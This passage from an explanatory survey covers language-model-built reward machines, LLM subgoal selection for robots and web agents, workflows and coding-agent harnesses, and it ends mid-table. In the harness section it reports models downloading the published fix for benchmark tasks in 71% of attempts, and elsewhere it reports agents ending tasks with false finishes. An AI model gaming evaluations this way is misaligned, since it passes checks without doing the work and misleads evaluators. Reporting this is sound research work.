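A program combined the separate machines. When Gemma had to write the whole machine at once, it failed every time on three robot tasks whose steps can be done in more than one order. One was "open both the drawer and the window". The agent can open either one first, just as it can get either wood or iron first for the bridge.

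This test is stricter than using a language model as the judge, but the agents in the learning experiments used the expert-written machines. The experiments therefore tested the generated machines and the generated labels separately.

### Updating the belief

Vision-language models make mistakes, so RM-VLM keeps a probability for each machine state, as Parac and colleagues did with noisy sensors. Li, Chen and colleagues (2024) illustrate the reason in *Reward Machines for Deep RL in Noisy and Uncertain Environments* with the example of a robot that has to dig up gold and deliver it to a depot. The robot can't reliably tell gold from pyrite, and at one square that contains pyrite, it puts the probability of gold at 60%. If it accepts the likelier answer, it will set off for the depot with pyrite, and its record of the machine state will stay wrong.

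Keeping probabilities doesn't fully solve the problem, because the robot can count the same uncertain guess more than once. If it digs at that square five times and treats each answer as independent evidence, its belief that it has gold rises to $1 - 0.4^5$, or about 99%. As one alternative, Li and colleagues propose a model that estimates the machine state directly from the agent's whole history.

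RM-VLM still updates its belief from one step to the next, but it also uses knowledge about which labels can be true together:

$$\tilde{u}_t(u') \propto \sum_{u,\,L} \tilde{u}_{t-1}(u)\, P(L \mid u)\, P(\tilde{L} \mid L)\, \mathbf{1}[\delta_u(u, L) = u']$$

Here $P(L \mid u)$ is the probability that the labels $L$ are true when the machine is in state $u$, and $P(\tilde{L} \mid L)$ is the probability that the detector then reports $\tilde{L}$. The last factor keeps only the cases that lead to $u'$. The agent then rescales the results so they add up to 1.

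In Parac and Ardon's example, the agent has to reach a red object on a grid of 64 squares. Six squares contain objects, each of which is red, green or blue and either a circle or a triangle. The detector reports a true label 90% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. At the start, it reports "red" but no shape:

| What is true | Probability beforehand | Probability of this report | Product |
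|---|---|---|---|
| The agent is on an empty square | 58/64 | $0.05 \times 0.95^4 \approx 0.0407$ | 0.0369 |
| It is on a green or blue object | 4/64 | $0.05 \times 0.1^2 \times 0.95^2 \approx 0.0005$ | 0.00003 |
| It is on a red object | 2/64 | $0.9 \times 0.1 \times 0.95^3 \approx 0.0772$ | 0.0024 |

The first two cases leave the machine in its starting state, and the third completes the task. The probability that the task is complete is therefore $0.0024 / (0.0369 + 0.00003 + 0.0024)$, or about 6%. A red object must also have a shape, so it is more likely that the detector falsely reported "red" on an empty square. If the detector had reported both "red" and "circle", the probability would have been about 84%. An agent that trusted every label would have considered the task complete with either report.

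### How labelling errors affect learning

Parac and Ardon tested RM-VLM in a coloured grid, with a simulated robot arm, and in a 3D room where the agent collects balls and boxes. All the agents in the table learned from recordings instead of acting for themselves. The alternatives either imitated the recordings or used rewards from a vision-language model that judged the whole task. The ranges cover four tasks in each environment, averaged over five seeds:

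| Environment | RM-VLM success | Best alternative |
|---|---|---|
| Coloured grid | 95–100% | 0–34% |
| Robot arm | 53–98% | 2–73% |
| 3D room | 56–93% | 18–44% |

The recordings from the grid and the 3D room were unusually helpful because they came from a program that knew the tasks' reward machines. The program moved towards a useful object on most steps and acted randomly on the rest. The alternatives had the same recordings, but results might be worse with recordings of less purposeful behaviour.

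Gemma's labels were almost perfect in the grid and the 3D room. With the robot arm, Gemma was 97% accurate on whether the window was unlocked but only 59% accurate on whether it was fully open, where always answering "no" would have been 64% accurate.

Even so, RM-VLM succeeded 98% of the time at opening the drawer and window, the same as with perfect labels. Its machine specified that both must be unlocked before they can open, which rules out some false reports. Agents that trusted every label succeeded 59% of the time, and those that used a simpler belief update succeeded 49%. Both kinds of agent used machines without the "unlocked" states, so the difference doesn't come from the belief update alone.

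The structure did not compensate for every error. In the task of closing and locking the drawer and window, the success rate was 53% with imperfect labels and 97% with perfect ones. A different learning method reached 92% with the same imperfect labels but did worse on two other tasks.

Small error rates matter because mistakes accumulate. In one grid task, the agent had to visit six objects in an order determined by their colours. When Parac and Ardon flipped 2% of the labels at random, an agent that treated every label as correct had the wrong machine state at some point in 46% of its attempts. It succeeded 55% of the time, while the agent with the full belief update succeeded 79% of the time. These errors were independent, but a vision model may make the same mistake on many similar images, which could make the agent's beliefs wrong, as happened with the gold-digging robot.

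RM-VLM also needs estimates of how often the detector is wrong. Parac and Ardon obtained these from a small set of correctly labelled recordings. The method tolerated some error in the estimates, but with 5% of labels flipped, assuming twice the true error rate reduced success from 52% to zero.

### Reward code without a machine

A language model can also write a reward function directly, without an automaton. Eureka (2023) gives the model a task description and the environment's code. The model writes several reward functions, a learning algorithm trains an agent with each one, and the model uses the results to improve the best candidate. *MLREF* (Liu, Wang and colleagues, 2026) used Eureka for comparison, with five rounds of 16 candidates each, or 80 training runs.

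MLREF divides the reward into reusable pieces of code, called modules, and adds them together with weights:

$$R(s, a) = \sum_k w_k\, m_k(s, a)$$

For the bridge, one module might reward the agent for approaching wood and another for holding it. After each round, the language model can add, delete or revise modules. The system keeps the successful ones and returns to the previous collection if every new version performs much worse. Each module's weight depends partly on the language model's judgement and partly on how closely the module's reward tracked performance during training.

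Liu and colleagues tested both methods on 17 simulated robot tasks. On the ten manipulation tasks, MLREF had the highest average score, 0.708 compared with Eureka's 0.664, but it was the best method on only two of them. In a test on three tasks, changing the language model from DeepSeek-V4-Flash to GPT-4o reduced MLREF's performance to 41% of its original level on average.

MLREF's formula depends only on the current state and action, so, unlike a reward machine, it can't take earlier steps into account unless the state records them. Reward code suits skills such as running or catching an object, where the reward depends on measurements like speed or distance.

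Eureka and MLREF train an agent, measure its performance and revise the reward. This automates a check that ARM-FM left to a person in Meta-World, where the rewards had encouraged the wrong behaviour. The process takes many training runs, and somebody still has to define the performance measure.

### What a person still checks

Some mistakes are easy for a program to find. Creus Castanyer and colleagues argue that generated rewards leave the best policy unchanged if, among other conditions, no loop in the machine has a positive total reward. They write that all their machines meet this condition, but the Meta-World machine in their appendix does not. It gives 0.2 for approaching an object and 0.4 for then grasping it. Letting go gives -0.4 and returns the machine to its starting state, so the robot can repeat the loop and gain 0.2 each time. They don't report a robot exploiting this loop,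 but a program could have detected it by adding up the rewards.

Errors in labelling code can be harder to find because the reward machine may look correct. In one MiniGrid task, the generated function for detecting entry to the goal room checks only whether the agent is in the leftmost five columns. The function works only if the goal room is in those columns, and a person would have to compare the code with the map to notice this assumption.

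A reward machine can also be formally valid but describe the wrong task. *Toward Safe LLM Agents* (2026), a survey, reports that language models usually produce valid notation when translating ordinary language into formal specifications, but often get the meaning wrong. On one benchmark, GPT-4o captured the intended meaning in 24.8% of its translations into PDDL, a standard planning language, and the best fine-tuned model did so in 34.2%. These figures aren't directly comparable with RM-VLM's much better results on 12 short commands. A program that checks an agent's plan against a mistranslated safety rule can approve an unsafe plan.

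*CEDAR* (2026) uses a language model to judge whether example sequences of events satisfy an instruction, then learns an automaton from the answers. It adds failures during execution as further examples, which can correct some of the model's mistakes. But the model still interprets the instruction, so a person may need to check its answers too.

Language models can now draft most of the automaton for short, explicit commands. A person still needs to confirm that its stages describe the intended task and to label enough examples to find out how often the event detector is wrong.

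## Can language models choose the subgoals for robots and game-playing agents?

A reward machine has to exist before the agent starts learning, but a language model can also help later by choosing subgoals while the agent acts. Its plan may contain steps that the agent can't carry out. *Do As I Can, Not As I Say* (Ahn, Brohan and colleagues, 2022) gives the example of a person who has spilled a drink and asks a robot for help. A language model may suggest using a vacuum cleaner, which is useless if there isn't one in the room or the robot can't operate it.

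### Scoring skills by whether they can succeed

Their system, SayCan, doesn't let the language model write whatever it likes. The robot has a fixed set of skills, each with a short description such as "find a sponge", and the language model only estimates how likely each description is as the next step. A second model, the value function, estimates the chance that the skill would succeed from the robot's current situation. SayCan multiplies the two numbers and runs the skill with the highest score:

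$$\text{score}(\ell) = p(\ell \mid i)\; p(c \mid s, \ell)$$

Here $\ell$ is the description of a skill, $i$ is the instruction together with the steps chosen so far, $s$ is the current state, and $c$ means that the skill succeeds. The value function comes from ordinary reinforcement learning with a reward of 1 for success and 0 for failure, so without discounting, the expected return is the probability of success.

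Suppose the agent in the crafting world has no materials and the instruction is "make a bridge". The language model gives "use factory" a probability of 0.6 and "get wood" 0.3. The value function estimates the chance of success at 0.05 for the factory and 0.8 for the wood. "Use factory" scores $0.6 \times 0.05 = 0.03$ and "get wood" scores $0.3 \times 0.8 = 0.24$, so the agent fetches wood. SayCan then adds "get wood" to the text and scores every skill again, repeating this until "done" scores highest.

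This works only if the designer has defined success well, because the value function estimates only the chance that a skill will succeed by that definition, even if the skill wouldn't help with the task. If "use factory" counted as a success whenever the machine ran, even empty, its chance of success might be 0.9. Its score would then be 0.54, and the agent would run an empty factory.

Ahn and colleagues gave a kitchen robot 101 instructions, such as "bring me a fruit". In a mock kitchen where the robot had trained, their system, SayCan, chose a correct sequence of skills for 84% of the instructions and successfully carried out 74%. In a real kitchen, it chose correctly for 81% and carried out 60%. When the robot's policy received each instruction whole, with no language model to break it up, it completed none of them.

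Without the value functions, the share of correct plans fell from 84% to 67%. The drop was largest, from 64% to 18%, on 11 instructions that tested whether the system took account of the current situation, for example when the robot was already holding the drink. In a typical case on the project page for *Do As I Can, Not As I Say*, the language model scores "pick up the sponge" higher than "find a sponge", but the system chooses "find a sponge" because no sponge is within reach.

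### Plans written as programs

A language model can also write its plan as code. *Code as Policies* (2022) shows the model a few commands with matching programs, then asks it to write a program for a new command. The program can contain loops and conditions, and it can call functions that detect objects or move the robot. If it calls a function that doesn't exist yet, the model writes that function too. For the bridge, the model might first write `get("wood")`, `get("iron")` and `use(factory)`, and then define `get`. This resembles how an HTN planner breaks up a task, except that nobody has written the methods in advance.

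Writing programs in this way solved 39.8% of the problems in HumanEval, the best result at the time, but HumanEval tests general programming rather than robot control. The survey *Beyond NL2Code* (2026) identifies the gap between the two as the central bottleneck, because code consists of discrete symbols while a robot's movements are continuous and depend on contact, calibration and chance. Later models still control robots through generated code, and *Gemini Robotics* (2025) describes doing so without any fine-tuning on robot actions.

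*Voyager* (2023) applies the idea to Minecraft. One language-model component proposes the next task, based on things like the agent's surroundings and inventory. A second writes a program for the task, and a third, the critic, checks whether the program succeeded. Voyager stores successful programs in a skill library so that later programs can call them. For example, a program for making a bridge could call an earlier one for getting wood. In a new Minecraft world, Voyager used its library to solve unfamiliar tasks from scratch, while the other methods in the comparison struggled.

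Using a language model to choose subgoals is easier in Minecraft than in a kitchen. Voyager's programs control the character through a ready-made software interface, so they don't need code for gripping an axe.

### Robot models that name the next subtask

Newer robot systems usually describe the next subtask in words and then turn those words into movement. The subtask can be any short phrase, not just one from a fixed list like SayCan's.

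*Hi Robot* (2025) uses two models of the same size. The upper model takes the camera images and the user's request and produces a command such as "pick up one slice of bread". The lower model converts the command into arm movements. The upper model chooses again every second, or as soon as the user says something, so a person can interrupt with "that's not trash" and the robot will put back the bowl it picked up.

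Black, Brown and colleagues (2025), in *π0.5*, use a single model for both jobs:

$$\pi(a, \hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell) = \pi(a \mid o, \hat{\ell})\;\pi(\hat{\ell} \mid o, \ell)$$

The model first uses the observation $o$ and the overall task $\ell$ to write a subtask $\hat{\ell}$, such as "pick up the plate". It then chooses the movements $a$ from the observation and the subtask alone. Similarly, the "get wood" network in a policy sketch receives no input identifying the overall task.

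In *Gemini Robotics 1.5* (2025), a planning model directs a separate action model, and both can write out their reasoning before they act. For example, when asked to pack a suitcase for London, the planning model can work out the steps and pass them to the action model. *Envisioning Agentic Robotics* (2026) lists more than a dozen other models built for this kind of reasoning. Robot models that work by predicting video also divide the work this way. In *Video Prediction Policy 2* (2026), a vision-language model writes the subtask plan, and the developers can use a general-purpose commercial model for this.

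People still supply much of the structure, but as training data. Black and colleagues labelled the subtasks in their robot recordings by hand and had experts direct the robot through household jobs one spoken step at a time. The spoken sessions supplied only about 11% of the examples of how to choose subtasks for their mobile robots, but the robot did significantly worse without them.

### What happens without the subtask step

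Black and colleagues compared several ways of choosing subtasks on four household jobs, such as putting dishes in the sink, in rooms the robot had never seen. The full model, which stated a subtask before acting, did best. The second-best model was also trained on subtask labels but went straight from the overall task to movements when it ran. A model trained without subtask labels did significantly worse. Much of the benefit therefore came from training on the labels, and a smaller part from stating the subtask before acting.

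The full model also did better than a human expert who chose its subtasks, and GPT-4 did worst. Black and colleagues suggest that the trained model learns strategies that help its own movements succeed. A person may choose a sensible subtask without knowing whether the robot handles it well.

In *Hi Robot*, by contrast, the human expert chose commands better than the system did. The robot worked almost flawlessly under human direction, so most of its remaining mistakes came from choosing the wrong command. The requests were harder, such as making a sandwich for someone allergic to pickles. The system's instruction accuracy was still over 40% higher on average than when GPT-4o chose the commands. A single model trained on the same data without a separate subtask step often ignored the details of a request and cleared the whole table.

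In *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* (2026), a robot's average score on long tasks, measured in steps, was 7.350 when it received one subtask at a time and 1.502 when it received the whole instruction at once. The score was lower with the whole instruction even though the robot's training demonstrations had been matched to whole instructions.

*SeeQ* (2026) tested subtasks in a value function that steers a robot's policy. The job was to hang up a shirt, with 24 attempts for each version:

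| Version | Successes |
|---|---|
| Policy without steering | 10 |
| Steering, with no subtask prediction | 8 |
| Steering, trained to predict the subtask but not using the prediction | 15 |
| Steering, with value estimates that depend on the predicted subtask | 22 |

The difference between 8 and 10 could easily be chance, but the difference between 8 and 22 is too big for that. As with π0.5, training on subtasks helped by itself, and using them at run time helped further.

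Robots sometimes need more than a written subtask. *ThinkingVLA* (2026) combines written reasoning with a predicted image of the near future. With only a written subtask, the robot succeeded in 69% of trials. Leaving out the image made no difference on the single-step job of hanging up a cup, but on long jobs the full system was 25 to 40 percentage points better than versions with only words or only images.

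Naming the subtask can also reduce performance. In *PDRVLA* (2026), a model predicted its own subtask and added it to the instruction. Its success rate fell when researchers changed the lighting, the wording of the instruction or the background textures, perhaps because a model that misreads an altered scene names the wrong subtask and then follows it.

### Rewards for suggested goals

A language model's suggestions can also guide training without controlling the agent. ELLM, the method in *Guiding Pretraining in Reinforcement Learning with Large Language Models* (2023), gives the language model a written description of what the agent sees and asks it for goals, such as "get wood" when the agent is beside a tree. The agent earns a reward when it does something that matches a suggestion closely enough. Unlike a novelty reward, this reward favours goals that seem useful. ELLM also removes goals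 that the agent has already achieved, so the agent can't keep collecting the same reward.

*A Subgoal-driven Framework for Improving Long-Horizon LLM Agents* (Wang, Gooding and colleagues, 2026) uses a similar idea to train agents that operate websites. Gemini 2.5 Pro writes a list of milestones for each task. For "open the first item on my GitLab to-do list", the milestones are logging in, finding the list, reading it and opening the first item.

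A second model then learns to estimate progress from successful attempts. Suppose an agent gets wood at step 4, gets iron at step 10 and finishes the bridge at step 12. Progress is 1/3 at step 4 and 2/3 at step 10, and the training labels rise evenly in between, so step 7 has a label of 0.5. During reinforcement learning, the agent receives an extra reward for each increase in estimated progress $P$:

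$$r' = r + \alpha\,[P(s_{t+1}) - P(s_t)]$$

This looks like the potential-based shaping of Ng and colleagues, but it leaves out the discount factor, and the estimate of progress changes during training. So the guarantee that shaping won't change the best policy no longer holds exactly, as Wang and colleagues acknowledge.

Their agent, based on the small open model Gemma 3 12B, went from completing 6.4% of tasks to 43.0% on WebArena-Lite, a set of 165 web tasks. Most of the gain came from imitating demonstrations, which raised the figure to 30.9%. Reinforcement learning without the progress estimate reached about 35%, so the milestones account for roughly the last 8 points.

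Wang and colleagues also found that 79% of the attempts that reached every milestone succeeded. But only 60% of the successful attempts had reached every milestone. In the other 40%, the agent skipped at least one. A system that required every milestone would have rejected those successful attempts, which is a good reason to use generated milestones as advice.

### Impossible steps, missed preconditions and false finishes

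Generated plans often contain steps the agent can't perform at that moment. *Embodied Agent Interface* (2024) put such feasibility errors at 45.2% in tests of language models on household tasks. Missing steps accounted for 19.5% and unnecessary ones for 14.2%. Models often left out a precondition that people rarely mention, such as standing up before walking to the kitchen.

Those were 2024 models, so the rates may be out of date, but the same kinds of error have persisted. *SIMMER* (2026) found that the most common immediate failure in its kitchen tasks was ignoring the agent's physical limits. For example, models had an agent that could hold only one object grab an egg while it was holding a bowl. They also failed to keep track of changes, for instance by having the agent open a refrigerator that was already open. The mix of errors was similar across models, even though some performed much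 better than others.

An agent can also stop before the task is complete. SayCan planned 73% of its longest tasks correctly. Most of its failures on those tasks came from choosing "done" too soon, for example after bringing only one of two objects. Across all 101 instructions, Ahn and colleagues attributed 65% of the errors to the language model and 35% to the value functions.

Web agents can also fail to finish because they repeat themselves. In Wang and colleagues' tests, Gemini 2.5 Pro got stuck in 48% of its attempts and ended with a wrong answer in about 10%. After milestone training, the Gemma agent got stuck in about 21% of attempts, compared with 33% after imitation alone, but it ended with a wrong answer in about 31%.

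Wang and colleagues give two reasons for the false finishes. Training rewards successful endings heavily, so agents learn to end the task even when they aren't sure. The language model that judged success also tended to accept attempts that reached the right page, without checking the details of the answer. A faulty judge, like a faulty labelling function in a reward machine, gives the agent credit for something that didn't happen.

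### Feedback and replanning

SayCan chooses a new skill after every step, but it adds the last skill to its text whether or not the skill worked. If the agent fails to get wood, the text still lists "get wood", and the language model may move on to the iron. The value function might later give a low score to using the factory, but the language model doesn't receive the reason. Ahn and colleagues point to a follow-up system that reports the outcome of each step in words, using success detectors, descriptions of the scene or comments from a person.

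According to *VoyagerVision* (2025), Voyager's critic can report that the Minecraft agent has too little iron for a sword, or that the game has no copper swords. The agent needs another subgoal in the first case and a different task in the second.

A checklist can serve the same purpose. When Wang and colleagues had Gemini 2.5 Pro review its milestones at every step, its success rate rose from 23.0% to 32.1%, and the share of attempts that got stuck fell from 48% to 40%. Wrong endings rose slightly, from 9.5% to 12.0%. The model checked its own progress, so it could still mark a milestone as complete when it hadn't reached it.

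An agent can still fail at a subgoal after a language model identifies the missing precondition. *Conditional Multi-Stage Failure Recovery for Embodied Agents* (2025) describes a household agent that handles failures in stages. At the second stage, a language model looks for unmet preconditions and adds steps to meet them. It listed unmet preconditions for 93% of the subgoals that reached this stage, but only 14% of the subgoals handled there succeeded. In a sample of 30 that still failed, the model had listed the wrong preconditions in only four. In 16 the agent couldn't find the object it needed, and in 10 it failed to carry out a correct step for no obvious reason.

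An agent can also learn rules from its failures. In an example from *RPMS* (2026), an agent tries three times to take a potato from a countertop, and nothing happens. The system then stores a rule that the agent must be at the location, and the container must be open, before it takes anything. This rule is much like the precondition a designer would write for an HTN operator, but the system derives it from failure. Such rules can be too broad, as this one is, because it requires an open container even when the object is on a countertop.

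A failed plan can still be a useful starting point for a search. In *Prime the search* (2025), a language model sometimes met only four of six goals or told a robot to put a plate behind a closed door. A search program that started from the failed plan found that the robot should open the door first.

All of these repairs depend on noticing the failure. *Enhancing Robustness in Language-Driven Robotics* (2024) distinguishes a missing subgoal from a badly specified one. If the plan leaves out "walk to the table", the robot's grasp fails and feedback can prompt the planner to add the step. If the subgoal is "get wood" but the task needs a particular kind of wood, the step appears to succeed, and nothing prompts a correction. A symbolic check like ChatHTN's would catch this only if someone had specified the kind of wood in the intended effect.

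The system must also decide when to move to the next subtask. If it moves on too early, the robot may let go before it has a firm grip, and if it moves on too late, the robot wastes time on a finished step. *Hi Robot* avoids this decision by choosing a new command every second. *Let the Mind Conceive, Let the Hand Achieve* instead trains a separate evaluator to detect when a subtask is complete. Given six recent camera frames, the evaluator switched at the right time more often than the other learned methods, but less reliably than an evaluator with access to the true state.

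## Do hand-written workflows still help language-model agents?

In a partial program, a person writes the fixed parts and a learner works out the remaining choices through practice. A language model can often make those choices without practice, because its training text included some information about wood, iron and factories.

*Building effective agents*, a December 2024 guide from Anthropic, the developer of Claude, distinguishes workflows from agents. In a workflow, code written in advance determines the order of the steps, and the model carries them out. In an agent, the model chooses what to do next and which tools to use, repeating until the task is finished or a limit stops it.

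Here is the bridge task as a workflow:

```
def make_bridge():
    while missing("wood", "iron"):
        item = ask_model("Which material next?", missing("wood", "iron"))
        source = ask_model("Which source?", squares_with(item))
        go_to(source)
        act("use")
    go_to(factory)
    act("use")
```

This is the earlier partial program with `ask_model` in place of `choose`, except that ordinary path-finding code now controls the walking. The model answers four questions, two for each material. To build an agent instead, the developer would give the model tools called `look`, `go_to` and `use`, and the request "make a bridge". The model would then have to choose at least six actions, and nothing would stop it from going to the workbench.

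The workflow fails if the developer overlooked something. Suppose the only iron lies behind trees that the agent can't pass without an axe. `go_to` finds no path, and the program has no step for making an axe, but an agent choosing its own steps could decide to make one.

### Common workflows

Anthropic describes five patterns:

- In prompt chaining, each model call works on the output of the previous one, and code can check the result in between.
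- In routing, the first call classifies the input, and the program sends it to a specialised prompt or a cheaper model.
- In parallelisation, several calls work at the same time, either on different parts of the task or on the same part, so that the program can take a vote.
- In the orchestrator-workers pattern, one call divides the task and others do the pieces.
- In the evaluator-optimiser pattern, one call writes a draft and another criticises it, repeatedly.

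The boundary between workflows and agents isn't sharp. In the orchestrator-workers pattern, the model chooses the subtasks, and the code specifies only how the model delegates them.

Anthropic recommends workflows for well-defined tasks, because they are more predictable, and agents for tasks where nobody can foresee the number of steps. Agents cost more, and their errors can compound. For many applications, Anthropic suggests a single model call with retrieved documents and a few examples, advice that *Software Engineering for LLM-Based Agents* (2026) repeats. Anthropic's guide draws on its experience with customers and doesn't measure how much more predictable workflows are.

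### Training the model inside a written program

DSPy is a Python library for writing programs with several language-model calls. Each call is a module with its own prompt, and ordinary code passes results between modules. DSPy can tune the prompts by trying different instructions and examples and keeping those that give the best final results. *Composing Policy Gradients and Prompt Optimization for Language Model Programs* (Ziems, Soylu and colleagues, 2025) added reinforcement learning, which changes the model's weights.

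Their method extends GRPO, a common way of training language models. GRPO samples a group of answers to the same prompt and compares each answer's reward $r_i$ with the rest of the group:

$$\hat{A}_i = \frac{r_i - \text{mean}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}{\text{std}(r_1, \dots, r_G)}$$

Training makes answers with a positive $\hat{A}_i$ more likely and answers with a negative one less likely. But in a program with several modules, the reward arrives only at the end. Ziems and colleagues run the whole program 12 times on each training example and group matching calls, such as the second call to a particular module in every run. They give each call the reward of its whole run.

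Suppose the bridge workflow runs four times with a step limit, and two runs finish in time. The rewards are 1, 1, 0 and 0, so the mean and the standard deviation are both 0.5. Every answer in a successful run gets $+1$, and every answer in a failed run gets $-1$. A sensible choice of tree therefore gets $-1$ if a poor choice of iron deposit made the run miss the limit, and the program needs many runs to average out such errors.

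Ziems and colleagues tested this on three programs with two small open models of about 8 billion parameters each. One program uses a single module to sort bank customers' questions into 77 categories. Another removes private details from a request before sending it to an external model. The third searches Wikipedia four times for evidence about a claim. The average score was 66.3 without tuning, 70.0 with tuned prompts, 71.2 with reinforcement learning, and 73.4 with tuned prompts followed by reinforcement learning.

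The training changed how the search module worded its queries. For one claim about a television series, the untrained model searched with a full question and found none of the three relevant documents. It found two with tuned prompts. After reinforcement learning, it searched with a string of names and found all three.

Reinforcement learning took an average of 18.7 hours on two H100 graphics processors, compared with 1.4 hours on one for prompt tuning. Reinforcement learning used about 27 times as much processor time and scored only 1.2 points higher, so prompt tuning is the obvious place to start. The experiment doesn't show whether dividing the tasks into modules helped, because every version ran the same hand-written program.

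### Searching over the open choices

*EnCompass* (Li, Solar-Lezama and colleagues, 2025) leaves the model unchanged and searches for good answers during each run. The programmer writes the workflow as if every model call gave a good answer, then adds `branchpoint()` before each call that might give a bad one and `record_score()` to record how well the run is going. EnCompass saves the program's state at every branchpoint, so it can go back, ask the model again and continue from the new answer.

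John McCarthy proposed an early version of this idea, an operator called `amb` that takes a list of alternatives and chooses one that will work out. EnCompass isn't given a list, so it samples alternatives from the model.

A programmer can switch between search methods by changing a few settings. The simplest method runs the whole workflow several times and keeps the best result. Another samples each step several times and continues only from the best answer so far. Beam search combines the two by keeping several unfinished runs and sampling several continuations of each.

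The earlier example with two trees shows why it can help to keep more than one run. The nearer tree is in the wrong direction from the factory, so the route through it takes 18 steps, while the route through the other tree takes 12. If the score counts the steps walked so far, a search that keeps only the best run picks the nearer tree, but a beam search that keeps a run for each tree finds the shorter route.

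Li and colleagues mainly tested a workflow that translates Java programs into Python, one file and one function at a time. After each translation, the model writes test inputs, and the workflow checks whether both versions produce the same outputs. Adding a flexible search to this workflow took 75 lines of code with EnCompass and 423 without it.

On a 622-line program, beam search over both files and functions performed best, although its lead over the second-best method could have been chance ($p = 0.2$). Results improved in proportion to the logarithm of the cost, so each doubling of the budget produced roughly the same gain. On four larger programs, where runs cost between $13.50 and $39, the same method beat two simpler searches at equal cost. Caltech's *Helping AI Systems Recover from Mistakes and Find Optimal Solutions* reports that beam search raised accuracy from 15% to 40%.

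The score measures agreement on tests the model wrote itself, so it may overstate how much of the translation was correct. The method also requires that the program can restore an earlier state. Li and colleagues restored folders of code with the version-control system Git, but a robot can't undo cutting down the wrong tree.

### A fixed pipeline for repairing software

Xia, Deng and colleagues (2024), in *Agentless*, asked whether a language model needs to be an agent to repair software. Their system takes a bug report and a repository and always follows the same steps:

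1. The model reads the names of the files and folders and picks the suspicious ones. A text-similarity search adds others.
2. The model sees an outline of these files and picks classes and functions to examine. It then reads their code and chooses where to make changes, doing this last part four times.
3. For each of the four sets of locations, it writes ten patches.
4. The program tests the 40 patches, using the repository's own tests and a new test that the model wrote to reproduce the bug. It submits the most common patch among those that did best.

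On SWE-bench Lite, a set of 300 real issues from Python projects, Agentless with GPT-4o fixed 32.0%, more than any other open-source system at the time, at an average cost of $0.70 per issue. AutoCodeRover, an agent using the same model, fixed 30.7%. Another agent, SWE-agent, fixed 23.0% with Claude 3.5 Sonnet at $1.62 per issue, and read and wrote more than six times as much text as Agentless. Some commercial systems did better, up to 43%, but most of their developers published too little to show how. Xia and colleagues took the other systems' scores from leaderboards and papers instead of running those systems under the same conditions.

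Testing many patches contributed a lot to the result. The program fixed 96 issues when it chose patches using both kinds of test and a majority vote, but 77 with the vote alone. An agent could also test many patches, so the comparison doesn't isolate the benefit of a fixed order.

The pipeline's main weakness is that it can't return to an earlier step, whereas an agent that finds nothing wrong in one file can open another. In about 18% of the issues, the pipeline's list of suspicious files missed at least one file that the developers had changed. A bug can sometimes be fixed in a different file, but often the remaining steps had little chance of success.

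### A minimal loop with better models

Xia and colleagues attributed the agents' poor results to the models' limits. An agent might take 30 or 40 turns, and models in 2024 often failed to notice when an early step had gone wrong. As models improved, this became a weaker reason to use a pipeline.

mini-SWE-agent, from 2025, has almost no structure. The model has one tool, a command line, and according to the project's page on PyPI, a directory of Python packages, each step is simply added to the conversation. The maintainers of SWE-bench use it to compare models without the influence of a more elaborate harness.

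*SWE-bench Verified* is a set of 500 issues that people checked for quality. *From Question Answering to Task Completion* (2026) reports that mini-SWE-agent scored 52.8% on it with Claude 3.7 Sonnet and 76.8% with Claude Opus 4.5. The survey also lists scores from 33.6% to 53.6% for different systems using Claude 3.5 Sonnet, with Agentless in between, but only from 73.2% to 77.6% for systems using Claude Opus 4 or 4.5. This suggests that the surrounding software matters less with a strong model, though the second range covers only three systems and combines two models.

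These scores are now mostly of historical interest. OpenAI dropped the benchmark in February 2026 because some of its tests were flawed and models had seen some of the problems in training. Developers had also used different subsets of it; for example, Epoch AI's *SWE-bench Verified* lists 477 tasks for GPT-5 and 489 for Claude Sonnet 3.7.

Developers can also train a model as an agent, for example by rewarding it when a repository's tests pass. The model then learns its own way to search, edit and test, without a written order of steps. This training could make a model dependent on one harness. *What Does a Harness Buy?* (Liu and Han, 2026) cites a result in which models trained on recordings from one harness scored up to 29 percentage points lower in another. *DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash* (2026) reports that its model stayed robust across eight harness configurations, but the developer ran this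 test itself.

### The same model in different harnesses

Liu and Han ran seven models in three harnesses (Claude Code, mini-SWE-agent and OpenCode) and repeated many of the runs without changing anything. They blocked internet access because, in early trials with it, two families of models had downloaded the published fix in 71% of attempts. The table shows how many of the 45 hardest usable SWE-bench Verified tasks three of the models solved, with repeated runs separated by commas:

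| Model | mini-SWE-agent | Claude Code | OpenCode |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen3.6-35B-A3B | 15, 13 | 11, 10 | 11, 11 |
| DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash | 21, 20 | 24, 23 | 27, 27 |
| Claude Opus 5.5 | 37 | 36, 37, 36 | 38 |

No harness was consistently best. Switching harnesses typically changed the outcome of 13% of these tasks, as did rerunning the same harness. On a larger set of easier tasks, Claude Code and mini-SWE-agent differed by an average of 0.2 points across four models, even though Claude Code sends the model far more instructions.

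Some combinations of model and harness did affect scores. Qwen3.8-27B scored 8 to 9 points lower in OpenCode on the larger set, apparently because OpenCode didn't let the model continue when an answer reached the length limit. But DeepSeek-V4.1-Flash did best in OpenCode, so a harness's results with one model may not hold for another.

Two other comparisons found small differences in success and larger ones in the resources used. *SWE-Bench Pro V2* (2026) ran three models in three harnesses on 642 tasks. The task explained 32% of the variation in outcomes, the model 2.7% and the harness 0.3%. One model, Kimi K3, used twice as many tokens (units of text) per solved task in one harness as in another.

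In *The Scaffold Effect in Coding Agents*, Vats and Golev (2026) found that harnesses differed by 0 to 8 points in success but 40-fold in tokens per solved task. Their test had only 50 tasks, and their counts of solved tasks differ by up to two between tables. Part of the 40-fold difference may also come from how each harness counts tokens.

None of these studies tests a fixed workflow, because in every harness the model chooses the next action. *Inside the Scaffold* (2026) argues that who controls the loop may be the most basic difference between coding agents. The closest thing to written steps is the explicit verification in OpenHands-SDK, one of three harnesses in Vats and Golev's study. OpenHands-SDK succeeded in 11 of 16 attempts at writing new programs, compared with 6 of 16 for each of the other two. But it had no such advantage on most other kinds of task, and 16 attempts are too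 few to settle the question.

### Two scores for GPT-6 Astra

The largest recent harness effect comes from ARC-AGI-3, a benchmark of small turn-based games in which the player has to work out the rules and the goal without instructions. In September 2026, ARC Prize reported two scores for OpenAI's new model, 62.7% and 99.9%, in *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3*.

The lower score comes from the Standard harness, which is the same for every company's models. In that harness, Astra could carry forward only the notes it wrote for itself. The higher score comes from the Provider Adapter harness, which also kept the model's hidden reasoning from one request to the next and condensed long conversations.

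The two headline scores also used different settings for how much the model reasons. At the same settings, the difference is still large:

| Reasoning effort | Standard | Provider Adapter |
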